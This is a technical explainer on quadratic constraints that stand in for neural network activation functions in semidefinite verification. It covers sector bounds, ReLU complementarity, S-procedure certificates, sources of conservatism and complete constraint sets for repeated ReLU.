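# Sector, slope-restriction and incremental quadratic constraints for neural network activations

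## Replacing an activation function by inequalities

A quadratic constraint for an activation function is an inequality, quadratic in the function's input and output, that holds for every possible input. Researchers use these inequalities to prove properties of neural networks, for example that no small change to an image will alter its label, or that a network controlling a machine will keep it stable. They replace the function with the inequalities and pass the resulting problem to a convex optimisation solver. The best-known families are sector, slope-restricted and incremental constraints, which differ in how much of the function's shape they capture.

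### The network and the question

A feedforward network alternates two steps. A layer multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by weights and adds constants, the biases, which leaves each neuron with a single number v, its pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed scalar function φ, the activation function, and passes on w = φ(v). A network with one hidden layer is therefore

v = W₀x + b₀,  w = φ(v),  f(x) = W₁w + b₁,

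where φ acts on each entry of v separately. Common choices of φ are the ReLU, max(0, v), and the hyperbolic tangent.

Suppose every pixel of a picture may change by up to ε, and we want to know whether any of the infinitely many resulting pictures makes a wrong class outscore the right one. Without activations this would be easy, because f would be linear plus a constant, and the largest value of c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ over such a box is its value at the centre plus ε(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|). But a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation can take either sign behaves as one of two linear functions, so k such neurons allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. The exact problem is NP-hard, as Zhang (2020) points out in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, and most exact methods take time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas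 (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, ran an exact integer-programming method on random ReLU networks with ten inputs. It took 0.04 seconds on average with one hidden layer and 26 seconds with two, and they list no exact values for three or more.

### Dropping the function, keeping what it implies

These methods replace each activation function with constraints that it imposes on its input and output. For a ReLU neuron with input v and output w, w is never negative, never less than v, and always equal to either zero or v. The methods then treat v and w as free variables, linked to the rest of the network by the weights and to each other only by whichever of these constraints are kept.

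The looser system contains every combination of x, v and w that the real network can produce, plus others that it cannot. The method is therefore sound, meaning that any property that holds throughout the looser system also holds for the network. But if the looser system violates a property only at combinations the network never reaches, the property is true of the network and the method fails to prove it. This gap between what a certificate proves and what is true of the network is called conservatism. It makes poor results hard to interpret because, as Zhang observes, a poor result for a model that seems robust could come from a loose certificate or from an undiscovered weakness.

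Linear inequalities are simpler than quadratic ones, but they cannot express that one of two conditions must hold. The quadratic equation w(v − w) = 0 can, because a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so either w = 0 or w = v. Quadratic inequalities also translate directly into matrices, the form solvers require.

### From an inequality to a matrix

Take the weaker fact w(v − w) ≥ 0. It puts the output somewhere between zero and the pre-activation (a "sector" condition), and ReLU satisfies it. Doubled, to avoid fractions, it reads

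```
          [ 0   1 ] [ v ]
[ v  w ]  [ 1  -2 ] [ w ]   =   2vw - 2w²   ≥   0
```

The diagonal entries are the coefficients of v² and w², and each off-diagonal entry is half the coefficient of vw. Any quadratic expression without linear terms has exactly one such symmetric matrix.

A two-by-two matrix has a blind spot, though. Its quadratic form does not change when (v, w) becomes (−v, −w). The point (1, 1) lies on the ReLU graph, so every two-by-two constraint that is valid for ReLU must also admit (−1, −1), even though ReLU(−1) is 0. No such matrix can express w ≥ 0. The remedy is to append a constant entry 1 to the vector:

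```
             [ 0  0  0 ] [ v ]
[ v  w  1 ]  [ 0  0  1 ] [ w ]   =   2w   ≥   0
             [ 0  1  0 ] [ 1 ]
```

Fazlyab and colleagues include the 1 for this reason, and remark that their definition differs slightly here from the one used in robust control. The extra entry also makes room for biases. If v = ax + b, then

```
[ v ]   [ a  0  b ] [ x ]
[ w ] = [ 0  1  0 ] [ w ]
[ 1 ]   [ 0  0  1 ] [ 1 ]
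```

and, with M for the square matrix, a constraint matrix Q for (v, w, 1) turns into MᵀQM for (x, w, 1). Without the last column there would be nowhere to put b. Constraints on the difference between two evaluations of a network can do without the 1, because the bias cancels. That is the form in Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*.

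### A proof for one neuron

Consider a single ReLU neuron with weight 2 and bias −1, so that f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), and let x range over [0, 1]. The largest output is 1, at x = 1. A certificate has to get there from inequalities alone, and two are enough:

x(1 − x) ≥ 0, which keeps x in its interval, and

w(2x − 1 − w) ≥ 0, which is the ReLU fact from above with v = 2x − 1.

The goal is to show that w ≤ d for as small a d as possible. The S-procedure does this by looking for nonnegative numbers λ and μ, called multipliers, such that

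d − w − λ·x(1 − x) − μ·w(2x − 1 − w) ≥ 0 for all real x and w, with no side conditions.

If such numbers exist the proof is finished, because for any pair that satisfies the two inequalities the subtracted terms are nonnegative, and so d − w is nonnegative too. Removing the side conditions is the whole gain. Whether a quadratic expression is nonnegative everywhere depends only on its matrix, which must have no negative eigenvalue. Here the matrix, for the vector (x, w, 1), is

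```
[   λ       -μ        -λ/2   ]
[  -μ        μ      (μ-1)/2  ]
[ -λ/2    (μ-1)/2      d     ]
```

Its entries are linear in λ, μ and d. Minimising d under the condition that this matrix has no negative eigenvalue is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which a solver can find the global optimum. The answer is λ = 2, μ = 1 and d = 1, which gives a matrix with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. The same proof fits on one line:

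1 − w = 2·x(1 − x) + w(2x − 1 − w) + ½(1 − w)² + ½(2x − 1 − w)².

Every term on the right is nonnegative for the pairs in question, hence w ≤ 1.

For a larger network, only the size of the problem changes. The vector now holds the input, the output of every neuron and the constant 1. The theorem of Fazlyab and colleagues uses the sum of three matrices, one for the input set, one for the activations and one for the property to be proved. The first two contain the multipliers. If some choice of multipliers leaves the sum with no positive eigenvalue (the sign convention is the reverse of the one above), the property holds for every input in the set.

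### Two ways to lose

Conservatism enters this scheme at two separate places, and it helps to know which one is to blame for a weak bound.

One source of looseness is the description of the activation. The true minimum of the same neuron's output w is 0, but the pair x = 0, w = −1 satisfies both inequalities, since v = −1 and v − w = 0. No lower bound deduced from these two inequalities alone can therefore be better than w ≥ −1. Adding the inequality w ≥ 0 makes the lower bound exact.

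The S-procedure can also lose something by itself, even when the description is perfect. Keep the neuron and widen the input interval to [−2, 1], so that the pre-activation runs from −5 to 1. The largest output is still 1. This time use everything there is to know about ReLU, namely w(v − w) = 0, w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, showed how to use as an exact replacement for the function. Only true input-output pairs satisfy all three. Yet the best bound that multipliers can deliver is 9/8:

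9/8 − w = ½(x + 2)(1 − x) + ½·w(2x − 1 − w) + ½(x + ½ − w)².

Adding the constraints with fixed multipliers cannot prove a bound below 9/8, as the two pairs (x, w) ≈ (1.617, 2.117) and (−0.367, 0.133) show. Neither pair is on the graph, and the first lies outside the interval, but every constraint holds on average over the two: w(v − w) and (x + 2)(1 − x) average to zero, and w and w − v have positive averages. Any bound proved by such a sum must also hold for these averages, and the average of w is 9/8.

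Raghunathan and colleagues reach the same loss by a different route. They put 1, x, w and all their pairwise products in one matrix, which has rank one for any actual input. They drop the rank condition because it makes the problem nonconvex, and this admits matrices of higher rank, such as the averaged pair above, which has rank two. Zhang calls the relaxation tight when its solution is unique and has rank one.

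There is a cheap repair in this example. On [−2, 1] the graph lies below the straight line between its endpoints, w ≤ (x + 2)/3. Adding that inequality removes no point from the description, which was already exact, and still it brings the bound back to 1. Logically redundant inequalities can be worth having, then, and this is one reason why published descriptions of a function as simple as ReLU contain so many of them. (For one ReLU in isolation, Raghunathan and colleagues note, a linear program that includes this line is tighter than their semidefinite one. The order reverses once several neurons interact.)

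The S-procedure is lossless for a single quadratic constraint that some point satisfies strictly. This is the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971. According to *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007), this no longer holds in general with two or more constraints. For example, p² ≥ 1, q² ≥ 1, p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 together imply pq ≥ 1, but no linear combination of those four inequalities with trivially true ones produces it. One neuron with a bounded input already brings two constraints, so the S-lemma does not guarantee losslessness for a network.

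The relaxation can still be exact. Zhang studies the smallest change to an input that brings the output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. For one ReLU neuron with input −1 and target 1, the relaxation is exact when ρ is below ½ and loose when ρ is between ½ and 1. He proves that it is exact for one hidden layer under conditions on the weights and the target, and explains geometrically why it is usually loose for several layers.

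The measurements of Fazlyab and colleagues are consistent with this. On their random networks with one hidden layer, the true maximum averaged 1.07, the semidefinite bound 1.12 and a linear-programming bound 1.81. With two hidden layers, the three figures were 2.04, 2.52 and 7.62. At five layers, the semidefinite bound was 218.8 and the linear one about 3,005, with no exact value for comparison. The semidefinite bound's gap above the true maximum thus grew from about 5 per cent to more than 20 per cent with one extra layer, which is a reason for caution about deeper networks. However, these were small untrained networks from 2019, so the results are little guide to how today's solvers perform on trained ones.

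### From control theory to neural networks

Control engineers had been describing components by constraints on their inputs and outputs for decades, because they often do not know a component exactly or it varies with time. Pólik and Terlaky credit Lur'e and Postnikov with probably the first practical use of the S-procedure, in the 1940s, some thirty years before Yakubovich supplied the theory. Hashemi and colleagues trace the wider use of quadratic constraints in robust control through Zames (1966), Yakubovich (1992) and Megretski and Rantzer (1997). With a neural network, the analyst knows every activation function exactly but deliberately gives up some of that knowledge, because the solver can handle the inequalities but not the function. The 2018 relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues dealt with ReLU networks. A year later, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas introduced the S-procedure and extended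 the approach to general activation functions. By 2020 other groups were applying quadratic constraints to control loops containing a neural network, and related programs bounded how fast a network's output can change with its input.

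## Sector bounds

The one-neuron proof for ReLU rested on the inequality w(v − w) ≥ 0, which belongs to a family with two adjustable slopes. For numbers α ≤ β, a function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if every input v and its output w = φ(v) satisfy

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0.

The lines w = αv and w = βv cross at the origin and enclose two wedges, one on the right and one on the left, like a bow tie. The inequality holds only inside the wedges and on their edges. The output must lie between αv and βv, with αv as the lower bound for positive v and βv for negative v.

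The product form is safer than a plain pair of bounds because it accounts for the bounds swapping when v is negative. Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, define the sector with the product form but also write the assumption as αv ≤ φ(v) ≤ βv for all v. Taken literally, the second version excludes ReLU, because with α = 0 and β = 1 it requires 0 ≤ −1 at v = −1.

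### The matrix, and two other ways to write it

Multiplying out the product gives −αβv² + (α + β)vw − w². Doubled, as before, this is

```
          [ -2αβ   α+β ] [ v ]
[ v  w ]  [  α+β   -2  ] [ w ]   ≥   0
```

and α = 0, β = 1 gives back the ReLU matrix.

Stanford's lecture notes *Analysis of systems with sector nonlinearities* (2009) give two other forms of the same condition. Completing the square gives |w − mv| ≤ r|v|, where m = (α + β)/2 is the middle slope and r = (β − α)/2 is half the width, so the activation is a fixed gain m plus an error of magnitude at most r|v|. The other form is w = θv for some gain θ between α and β, which may vary with v.

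Junnarkar and colleagues use the middle-slope form to simplify their stability condition, replacing each activation by z = (w − mv)/r, which always lies in the sector [−1, 1]. For ReLU, max(0, v) = (v + |v|)/2, so z is exactly |v|, but the sector bound implies only |z| ≤ |v|.

### Reading off the sector of an activation

The smallest sector that contains φ runs from the infimum to the supremum of the gain φ(v)/v over all nonzero v.

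For ReLU, the ratio is 0 at every negative input and 1 at every positive one, so the sector is [0, 1] and the graph lies on its boundary. For tanh, the ratio is close to 1 near the origin and approaches 0 as |v| grows, so the sector is again [0, 1]. It cannot be narrowed unless v is bounded.

The exponential linear unit (ELU) has output w = v for v ≥ 0 and w = a(eᵛ − 1) for v < 0, where a is a positive parameter. The ratio w/v is 1 for positive v. For negative v, it is close to a near v = 0 and falls toward 0 as v decreases. The smallest sector is therefore [0, 1] when a ≤ 1 and [0, a] when a > 1. Fazlyab and colleagues mistakenly list [0, 1] for every positive a. With a = 2, the input v = −0.1 gives w ≈ −0.190 and w(v − w) ≈ −0.017. The sector [0, 1] requires w(v − w) to be nonnegative, so a certificate that used it for such a network would not be a proof.

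The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), lies in no such sector with finite slopes, because any function that does must pass through the origin. At v = 0 the sector inequality reduces to −w² ≥ 0, but the sigmoid equals 1/2 there, so the left-hand side is −1/4 for any α and β. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, move the crossing point of the two sector lines to (0, 1/2). Lines with slopes 0 and 1/4 then bound the sigmoid, though they call the resulting bound very conservative.

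### A whole layer

Each neuron in a layer satisfies its own inequality, possibly with its own sector [αᵢ, βᵢ]. Multiply each inequality by a number λᵢ ≥ 0 and add them up:

Σ λᵢ (wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0.

Every term is nonnegative, so the sum is too. That is the whole proof of the layer-wide constraint in Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. To write it as a matrix, let v and w now stand for the vectors of all inputs and all outputs, and put the αᵢ, βᵢ and λᵢ on the diagonals of matrices A, B and Λ:

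```
          [ -2ABΛ    (A+B)Λ ] [ v ]
[ v  w ]  [ (A+B)Λ    -2Λ   ] [ w ]   ≥   0
```

As an example, take one ReLU neuron and one leaky ReLU neuron, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 and so lies in [0.1, 1]. In the order (v₁, v₂, w₁, w₂) the matrix is

```
[  0       0       λ₁      0    ]
[  0     -0.2λ₂    0      1.1λ₂ ]
[  λ₁      0     -2λ₁      0    ]
[  0      1.1λ₂    0     -2λ₂   ]
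```

The solver chooses λ₁ and λ₂ separately, and so can lean on the neurons that matter for the property at hand.

The entries that would link the two neurons must all be zero. Suppose both neurons lie in the sector [0, 1] and the sum includes a cross term L·w₁(v₂ − w₂). The first activation could be the identity and the second could be constantly zero, since both functions lie in [0, 1]. Both ordinary terms then vanish and the sum is L·v₁v₂, which is negative for some inputs unless L = 0. Using cross terms requires information beyond each neuron's own sector.

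Control theory also has a sector for functions that take a whole vector to a vector. The slopes become matrices K₁ and K₂, with K₂ − K₁ symmetric and without negative eigenvalues, and φ lies in the sector [K₁, K₂] if

(φ(v) − K₁v)ᵀ(φ(v) − K₂v) ≤ 0 for all v.

The corresponding matrix, as Fazlyab and colleagues write it, is

```
[ -K₁ᵀK₂ - K₂ᵀK₁    K₁ᵀ + K₂ᵀ ]
[    K₁ + K₂           -2I    ]
```

Lecture notes on *Absolute stability* treat diagonal K₁ and K₂ as the special case of independent channels. Setting K₁ = A and K₂ = B gives the layer matrix above with every λᵢ fixed at 1.

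Fixing the multipliers at a common value makes the constraint much looser. Take two neurons in the sector [0, 1] with pre-activations (2, 0). Their separate sectors force w₁ to lie between 0 and 2 and w₂ to equal 0. The vector sector [0, I] requires only w₁(2 − w₁) − w₂² ≥ 0, which describes a disc of radius 1 around (1, 0). The disc includes (1, 1), where the second neuron outputs 1 from an input of 0. A layer that sets both outputs to the average of the two inputs lies in [0, I] and maps (2, 0) to (1, 1), so the vector sector suits maps that mix their coordinates. Separate multipliers are better for activations that act on each coordinate independently, because they give a tighter constraint.

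### What else lies in the sector

Any gain θ(v) that stays between α and β, however erratically it varies with v, gives a function in the sector. For example, the function that equals v when |v| < 1 and 0 otherwise lies in the sector [0, 1], although it is discontinuous. Different neurons may use different functions, and these may even change from one evaluation of the network to the next. Control engineers allow for this time variation in the definition. A Cambridge engineering handout, *Circle and Popov Criteria*, represents the component as a gain ψ(y, t) that depends on time as well as on the input y, and requires only that the gain stay between k₁ and k₂.

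A proof that uses only the sector therefore covers all these functions. The proof that a ReLU neuron with pre-activation 2x − 1 has output at most 1 for x in [0, 1] used only the sector [0, 1] and the range of x, so it also holds for tanh and for the function with the jump. The identity is in the same sector and reaches 1 at x = 1, so no proof that uses only the sector and the range of x can give a smaller bound for tanh, whose true maximum here is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76.

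Yin and colleagues study machines controlled by neural networks and remark that the sector over all inputs is often too coarse to prove stability. For example, the zero function lies in [0, 1], and if every activation were zero, a network without biases would send no control signal. A stability proof based on [0, 1] alone would therefore also prove the machine stable with its controller switched off. Yin and colleagues' test cases include an inverted pendulum, which falls over without control, so no such proof can exist for it, however well the network controls it.

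They avoid this by first bounding the pre-activations, which for tanh raises the lower slope above zero. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) does the same for tanh controllers of reaction-diffusion processes, using interval arithmetic to bound the pre-activations layer by layer.

A small example in the Stanford notes helps estimate how much of a weak bound comes from the size of the class and how much from the method. Three state variables drive one another in a loop through three nonlinear functions, each in the sector [1 − δ, 1 + δ], and the goal is to bound the total squared size of the state over time from a fixed start. With δ = 0 the system is linear and the total is 1.00. With δ = 0.05 the semidefinite program gives an upper bound of 1.65. The notes also simulate the system with the worst outputs the sector allows at each moment,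 which gives a total of 1.49. Members of the class can therefore cause roughly three quarters of the rise from 1.00 to 1.65, and at most a quarter is slack in the method. The worst outputs depend on the whole state, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times, and a fixed function might increase the total far less. From δ = 0.15 on, the program finds no certificate.

### A function that oscillates inside the sector

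Consider φ(v) = v(1 + sin 10v)/2. Its gain is (1 + sin 10v)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, so φ is in the same sector as ReLU and tanh. Its slope is

φ′(v) = (1 + sin 10v)/2 + 5v cos 10v,

and at v = 2π, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, this equals 1/2 + 10π ≈ 31.9. Between v ≈ 6.126 and v ≈ 6.440 the output climbs from 0 to 6.440, an average slope of 20.5. By v ≈ 6.754 it is back at 0.

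The swings get steeper farther from the origin, because the slope at v = 2πk is 1/2 + 10πk for every whole number k. The function therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, meaning that the ratio of output change to input change is unbounded over pairs of inputs. Yet |φ(v)| ≤ |v| everywhere. A sector bound limits how large an output can be relative to its input but not how fast the output changes, so it is useless by itself for Lipschitz bounds, which compare two evaluations of the network. As Junnarkar and colleagues note, an activation that passes through the origin and whose slope stays in [α, β] lies in the sector [α, β]. The converse is false, since the function above satisfies a sector bound but has unbounded slope.

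### What the sector leaves out

The sector bound does not capture an activation's curvature. At v = 2, tanh has levelled off at 0.964, but the sector allows any value from 0 to 2. ReLU has the same sector as min(0, v), its reflection through the origin. ReLU also satisfies the equation w(v − w) = 0, known as complementarity, which the sector bound relaxes to w(v − w) ≥ 0.

A function in the sector [0, 1] need not be monotone either. ReLU and tanh never decrease, but the oscillating function does. GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, also lie in this sector, and both decrease over part of the negative axis.

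Tanh stays between −1 and 1, but the sector widens as v grows, so at v = 10 it permits an output of w = 10. Adding the inequality (w + 1)(1 − w) ≥ 0 reduces the permitted range at v = 10 to [0, 1]. This inequality is also quadratic, although it requires a constant entry 1 in the vector.

The sector bound does not use the fact that all neurons in a network apply the same function. Suppose two tanh neurons receive the same input x and the network outputs w₁ − w₂. The true output is 0 for every x. The sector allows w₁ = x and w₂ = 0, or the reverse, so it allows any output between −|x| and |x|. No choice of λ₁ and λ₂ excludes these pairs, because they satisfy each neuron's inequality separately. Only a constraint that involves both neurons can exclude them.

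Each property that a sector bound omits has its own inequality, so an analyst can add only the ones a problem needs. *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (2022) lists the sector, slope, boundedness, positivity and complementarity as separate constraints, in a lemma credited to Drummond and colleagues. Each added constraint brings its own set of multipliers and makes the semidefinite program larger.

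## ReLU: the exact description and the sector bound

Three conditions describe ReLU completely:

w ≥ 0,  w ≥ v,  w(v − w) = 0.

ReLU satisfies all three conditions. Conversely, suppose that a pair (v, w) satisfies them. By complementarity, w = 0 or w = v. If w = 0, then w ≥ v gives v ≤ 0, so ReLU(v) = 0 = w. If w = v, then w ≥ 0 gives v ≥ 0, so ReLU(v) = v = w. In both cases, the pair lies on the graph of ReLU.

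The sector bound keeps only w(v − w) ≥ 0. The table lists the outputs that different subsets of the conditions allow for two inputs.

| Conditions kept | Outputs allowed at v = 2 | Outputs allowed at v = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| w(v − w) ≥ 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |
| w(v − w) = 0 | 0 or 2 | −2 or 0 |
| w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v | 2 or more | 0 or more |
| w(v − w) ≥ 0 and w ≥ 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| w(v − w) ≥ 0 and w ≥ v | 2 | −2 to 0 |
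| w(v − w) ≥ 0, w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v | 2 | 0 |

The description in the last row is also exact, although it has the sector inequality w(v − w) ≥ 0 in place of the equation. The two linear conditions make w and w − v nonnegative, so w(v − w) ≤ 0. Together with the sector inequality, this gives w(v − w) = 0. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) uses ReLU in this form.

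A small network shows what the linear conditions are worth. Take f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x, which equals |x|, and let x range over [−1, 1]. With w for the ReLU's output, f = 2w − x and

f² = x² − 4w(x − w).

The sector inequality gives f² ≤ x² ≤ 1, so f ≤ 1, which is exact. It also gives f ≥ −1, which is loose because the inequality permits w = 0 at x = 1, where f = −1. The linear conditions w ≥ 0 and w ≥ x make f = w + (w − x) a sum of two nonnegative numbers, so f ≥ 0, which is also exact.

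### A multiplier of either sign

In the S-procedure, each condition enters the proof with a multiplier. For one ReLU neuron, the conditions combine into

λ·w(v − w) + ν·(w − v) + η·w ≥ 0.

The multipliers ν and η must be nonnegative, because they belong to inequalities. The multiplier λ may be any real number, since w(v − w) is zero on the graph and stays zero whatever its coefficient. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, combine the conditions in this way. As a matrix, and doubled as before, the sum is

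```
             [  0     λ     -ν  ] [ v ]
[ v  w  1 ]  [  λ    -2λ   ν+η  ] [ w ]   ≥   0
             [ -ν    ν+η    0   ] [ 1 ]
```

If w(v − w) ≥ 0 and w(v − w) = 0 describe the same set once the linear conditions are present, it is not obvious why a negative λ should be of any use. The network f(x) = |x| gives an example. Suppose we want to prove that f(x)² ≥ x² for every x, so that the output is never smaller in size than the input. By the formula above,

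f² − x² = −4·w(x − w),

so λ = −4 finishes the proof at once. With λ ≥ 0 there is no proof. The S-procedure would need

f² − x² − λ·w(x − w) − ν·(w − x) − η·w ≥ 0

for all real x and w. At x = 2t and w = t, the left-hand side equals −(4 + λ)t² + (ν − η)t, which is negative for large t whatever the multipliers are.

This is because the S-procedure multiplies conditions by constants and adds them, but never multiplies them by each other. Deriving w(w − v) ≥ 0 from the linear conditions requires multiplying them together. A negative λ supplies that product directly. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also includes it explicitly in a list of products of the linear conditions.

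Allowing negative λ often changes nothing. If the property to be proved is a linear bound on the output, and the proof uses only the three conditions for each neuron and the range of the input, then λw² is the only term with w² in the certificate. The certificate's matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, so it has no negative diagonal entries, and λ has to be nonnegative anyway. The sign of λ matters when w² also appears elsewhere, for instance in a quadratic property like the one above or in a constraint (w − l)(u − w) ≥ 0 that keeps the neuron's output between known bounds l and u.

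### Why an exact description gives inexact bounds

In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) formulate the robustness of an image classifier as an optimisation problem. They minimise the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong one, subject to the three ReLU conditions for every neuron and a range for every variable. This formulation is exact, but they call it impractical to solve even for small networks. They relax it as Raghunathan and colleagues did, using a matrix P that holds all the pairwise products, and solve the resulting semidefinite program.

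Averaging, which kept the earlier bound at 9/8, also makes the program inexact here. Every condition is linear in the entries of P, so averages of the matrices P that come from actual inputs also satisfy the conditions, but an average of points on a bent graph usually lies off the graph.

Take a single ReLU neuron whose pre-activation v ranges over [−1, 1], and average the points (1, 1) and (−1, 0), both of which lie on the graph:

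- the average of v is 0 and the average of w is ½, so w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v hold on average;
- the averages of vw and w² are both ½, so w(v − w) = 0 holds on average;
- the average of v² is 1, so v² ≤ 1 holds too.

The relaxation therefore accepts w = ½ at v = 0, where the true output is 0. It accepts nothing higher, because of the identity

(1 + v)/2 − w = ¼(1 + v − 2w)² + ¼(1 − v²) + w(v − w).

Every term on the right has a nonnegative average, so the average of w is at most (1 + v̄)/2, where v̄ is the average of v.

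Adding more constraints of the same kind cannot fix this, because any quadratic constraint that is valid for ReLU on [−1, 1] holds at (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and therefore also holds on average over these two points. For a single neuron on this interval, the pairs (v, w) that satisfy the relaxation form the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

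On intervals that are not symmetric about zero, the relaxation accepts more than the triangle. Let v range over [l, u] with l < 0 < u. By complementarity, (2w − v)² and v² have the same average, and the constraint (v − l)(u − v) ≥ 0 keeps that average below (l + u)v − lu. Since the average of a quantity never exceeds the square root of the average of its square,

w ≤ ½(v + √((l + u)v − lu)),

and some average reaches this limit for every v in the interval. For [−1, 1] the square root equals 1, and the formula gives the side of the triangle. For [−5, 1] it gives w ≤ 1.118 at v = 0, where the side of the triangle is at 0.833. The limit peaks at v = ¼, with w = 9/8, the same 9/8 that the earlier neuron with input in [−2, 1] produced. Boyer and colleagues add the upper side of the triangle as a separate linear constraint for each neuron whose sign the input range leaves undecided.

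The relaxation of this neuron never exceeds the triangle on [−1, 1], so its bound on the largest output is still 1, which is correct. The bound can be loose when a network combines neurons. If two ReLU neurons receive the same input x in [−1, 1], the network output w₁ − w₂ is always 0. The sector inequality alone gives a bound of 1, as it would for the earlier pair of tanh neurons. Imposing all three conditions on each neuron only lowers the bound to ½, which is attained by averaging the triples (x, w₁, w₂) = (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The first triple violates w₂ ≥ x, but the relaxation requires this condition only on average, and x and w₂ both average 0.

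### Multiplying conditions across neurons

The linear conditions for different neurons can also be multiplied together. Since w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ x, the product w₁(w₂ − x) is nonnegative. Its average over the two triples is −½, so this constraint rules them out. In fact, it settles the whole example when combined with its mirror image, w₂(w₁ − x) ≥ 0, because

(w₁ − w₂)² = −w₁(w₂ − x) − w₂(w₁ − x) − w₁(x − w₁) − w₂(x − w₂).

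Each term on the right has an average of at most zero, so the average of (w₁ − w₂)² is zero, and the bound on w₁ − w₂ drops from ½ to the true value, 0.

For a layer of n neurons, the linear conditions make 2n numbers nonnegative, namely every wᵢ and every wᵢ − vᵢ. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use all products of two of these numbers, each with its own nonnegative multiplier. More generally, any quadratic expression that is nonnegative whenever its variables are nonnegative gives a valid constraint on these 2n numbers. The matrix of such an expression is called copositive. The expression 2pq is an example: it is nonnegative for nonnegative p and q, although its matrix

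```
[ 0  1 ]
[ 1  0 ]
```

has an eigenvalue of −1.

Together with complementarity, these products already contain another popular kind of constraint. ReLU is slope-restricted on [0, 1], meaning that every chord of its graph has a slope between 0 and 1, and so any two neurons satisfy (w₁ − w₂)(v₁ − v₂ − w₁ + w₂) ≥ 0. Multiplied out, the left-hand side is

w₁(v₁ − w₁) + w₂(v₂ − w₂) + w₁(w₂ − v₂) + w₂(w₁ − v₁),

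which consists of two complementarity terms and two products. An analyst who uses complementarity and all the products therefore gains nothing by adding the slope constraints. The converse fails. The ReLU description in the safety-verification paper by Fazlyab and colleagues consists of the three conditions and the slope constraints between neurons, and no choice of its multipliers produces the valid inequality w₁w₂ ≥ 0.

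Scaling ReLU's input by a nonnegative number also scales its output by the same number, so ReLU(3v) = 3·ReLU(v). Rescaling each neuron in a valid constraint by its own nonnegative factor therefore gives another valid constraint. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that this adds no new constraints when all the products are already included, because a matrix of nonnegative multipliers stays nonnegative after the rescaling. Rescaling can enlarge a family built from slope constraints alone.

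### Every valid constraint for a layer

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the complete set of valid quadratic constraints that involve only v and w, without the constant entry 1.

For a single ReLU neuron with input v and output w, the expression av² + 2bvw + cw² is nonnegative at every point of the graph if and only if a ≥ 0 and a + 2b + c ≥ 0. The first condition covers negative v, where w = 0 and the expression equals av². The second covers positive v, where w = v and the expression equals (a + 2b + c)v².

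The same argument works for n neurons, with one condition for each way of choosing which pre-activations are negative. Let dᵢ be the sign of vᵢ, either 1 or −1, and let uᵢ = |vᵢ|. Then vᵢ = dᵢuᵢ and wᵢ = ½(1 + dᵢ)uᵢ. With D for the diagonal matrix of the signs, the constraint matrix M turns into

```
       [     D     ]ᵀ     [     D     ]
M_D =  [ ½(I + D)  ]   M  [ ½(I + D)  ]
```

and the quadratic expression in v and w becomes uᵀM_D u. As v runs over all inputs with these signs, u runs over the vectors with nonnegative entries. The constraint thus holds for these inputs exactly when M_D is copositive, and it holds for all inputs exactly when M_D is copositive for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns. If the test fails for some pattern, then a nonnegative u with uᵀM_D u < 0 gives an actual ReLU input that violates the constraint.

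For example, the constraint 2w₁(w₂ − v₂) ≥ 0 for two neurons passes all four tests. The left side is zero when v₁ is negative, because w₁ = 0, and when both inputs are positive, because w₂ = v₂. When v₁ is positive and v₂ is negative, the left side is 2u₁u₂, whose matrix is copositive.

The same construction, the paper shows, works for leaky ReLU and for constraints on pairs of inputs.

### Which functions pass every test

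A second theorem in the paper states that only ReLU and its flipped version min(0, v), both applied to each entry, satisfy every constraint in the complete set. The flipped version cannot be excluded because constraints without the entry 1 have the sign symmetry described earlier.

The proof first uses complementarity with both signs of λ to show that each neuron has wᵢ = 0 or wᵢ = vᵢ. So if vᵢ is nonzero, exactly one of wᵢ and wᵢ − vᵢ is nonzero. The constraints on products between neurons then force these nonzero values to have the same sign across all neurons. At that input, every neuron therefore acts as a ReLU if the sign is positive and as the flipped version if it is negative.

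The theorem's statement omits two qualifications. One is that there must be at least two neurons, because the products compare one neuron with another. With a single neuron, any quadratic form with a ≥ 0 and a + 2b + c ≥ 0 is also nonnegative for the identity function, since w = v gives (a + 2b + c)v². The same is true of any function that outputs either 0 or v at each input, including the zero function.

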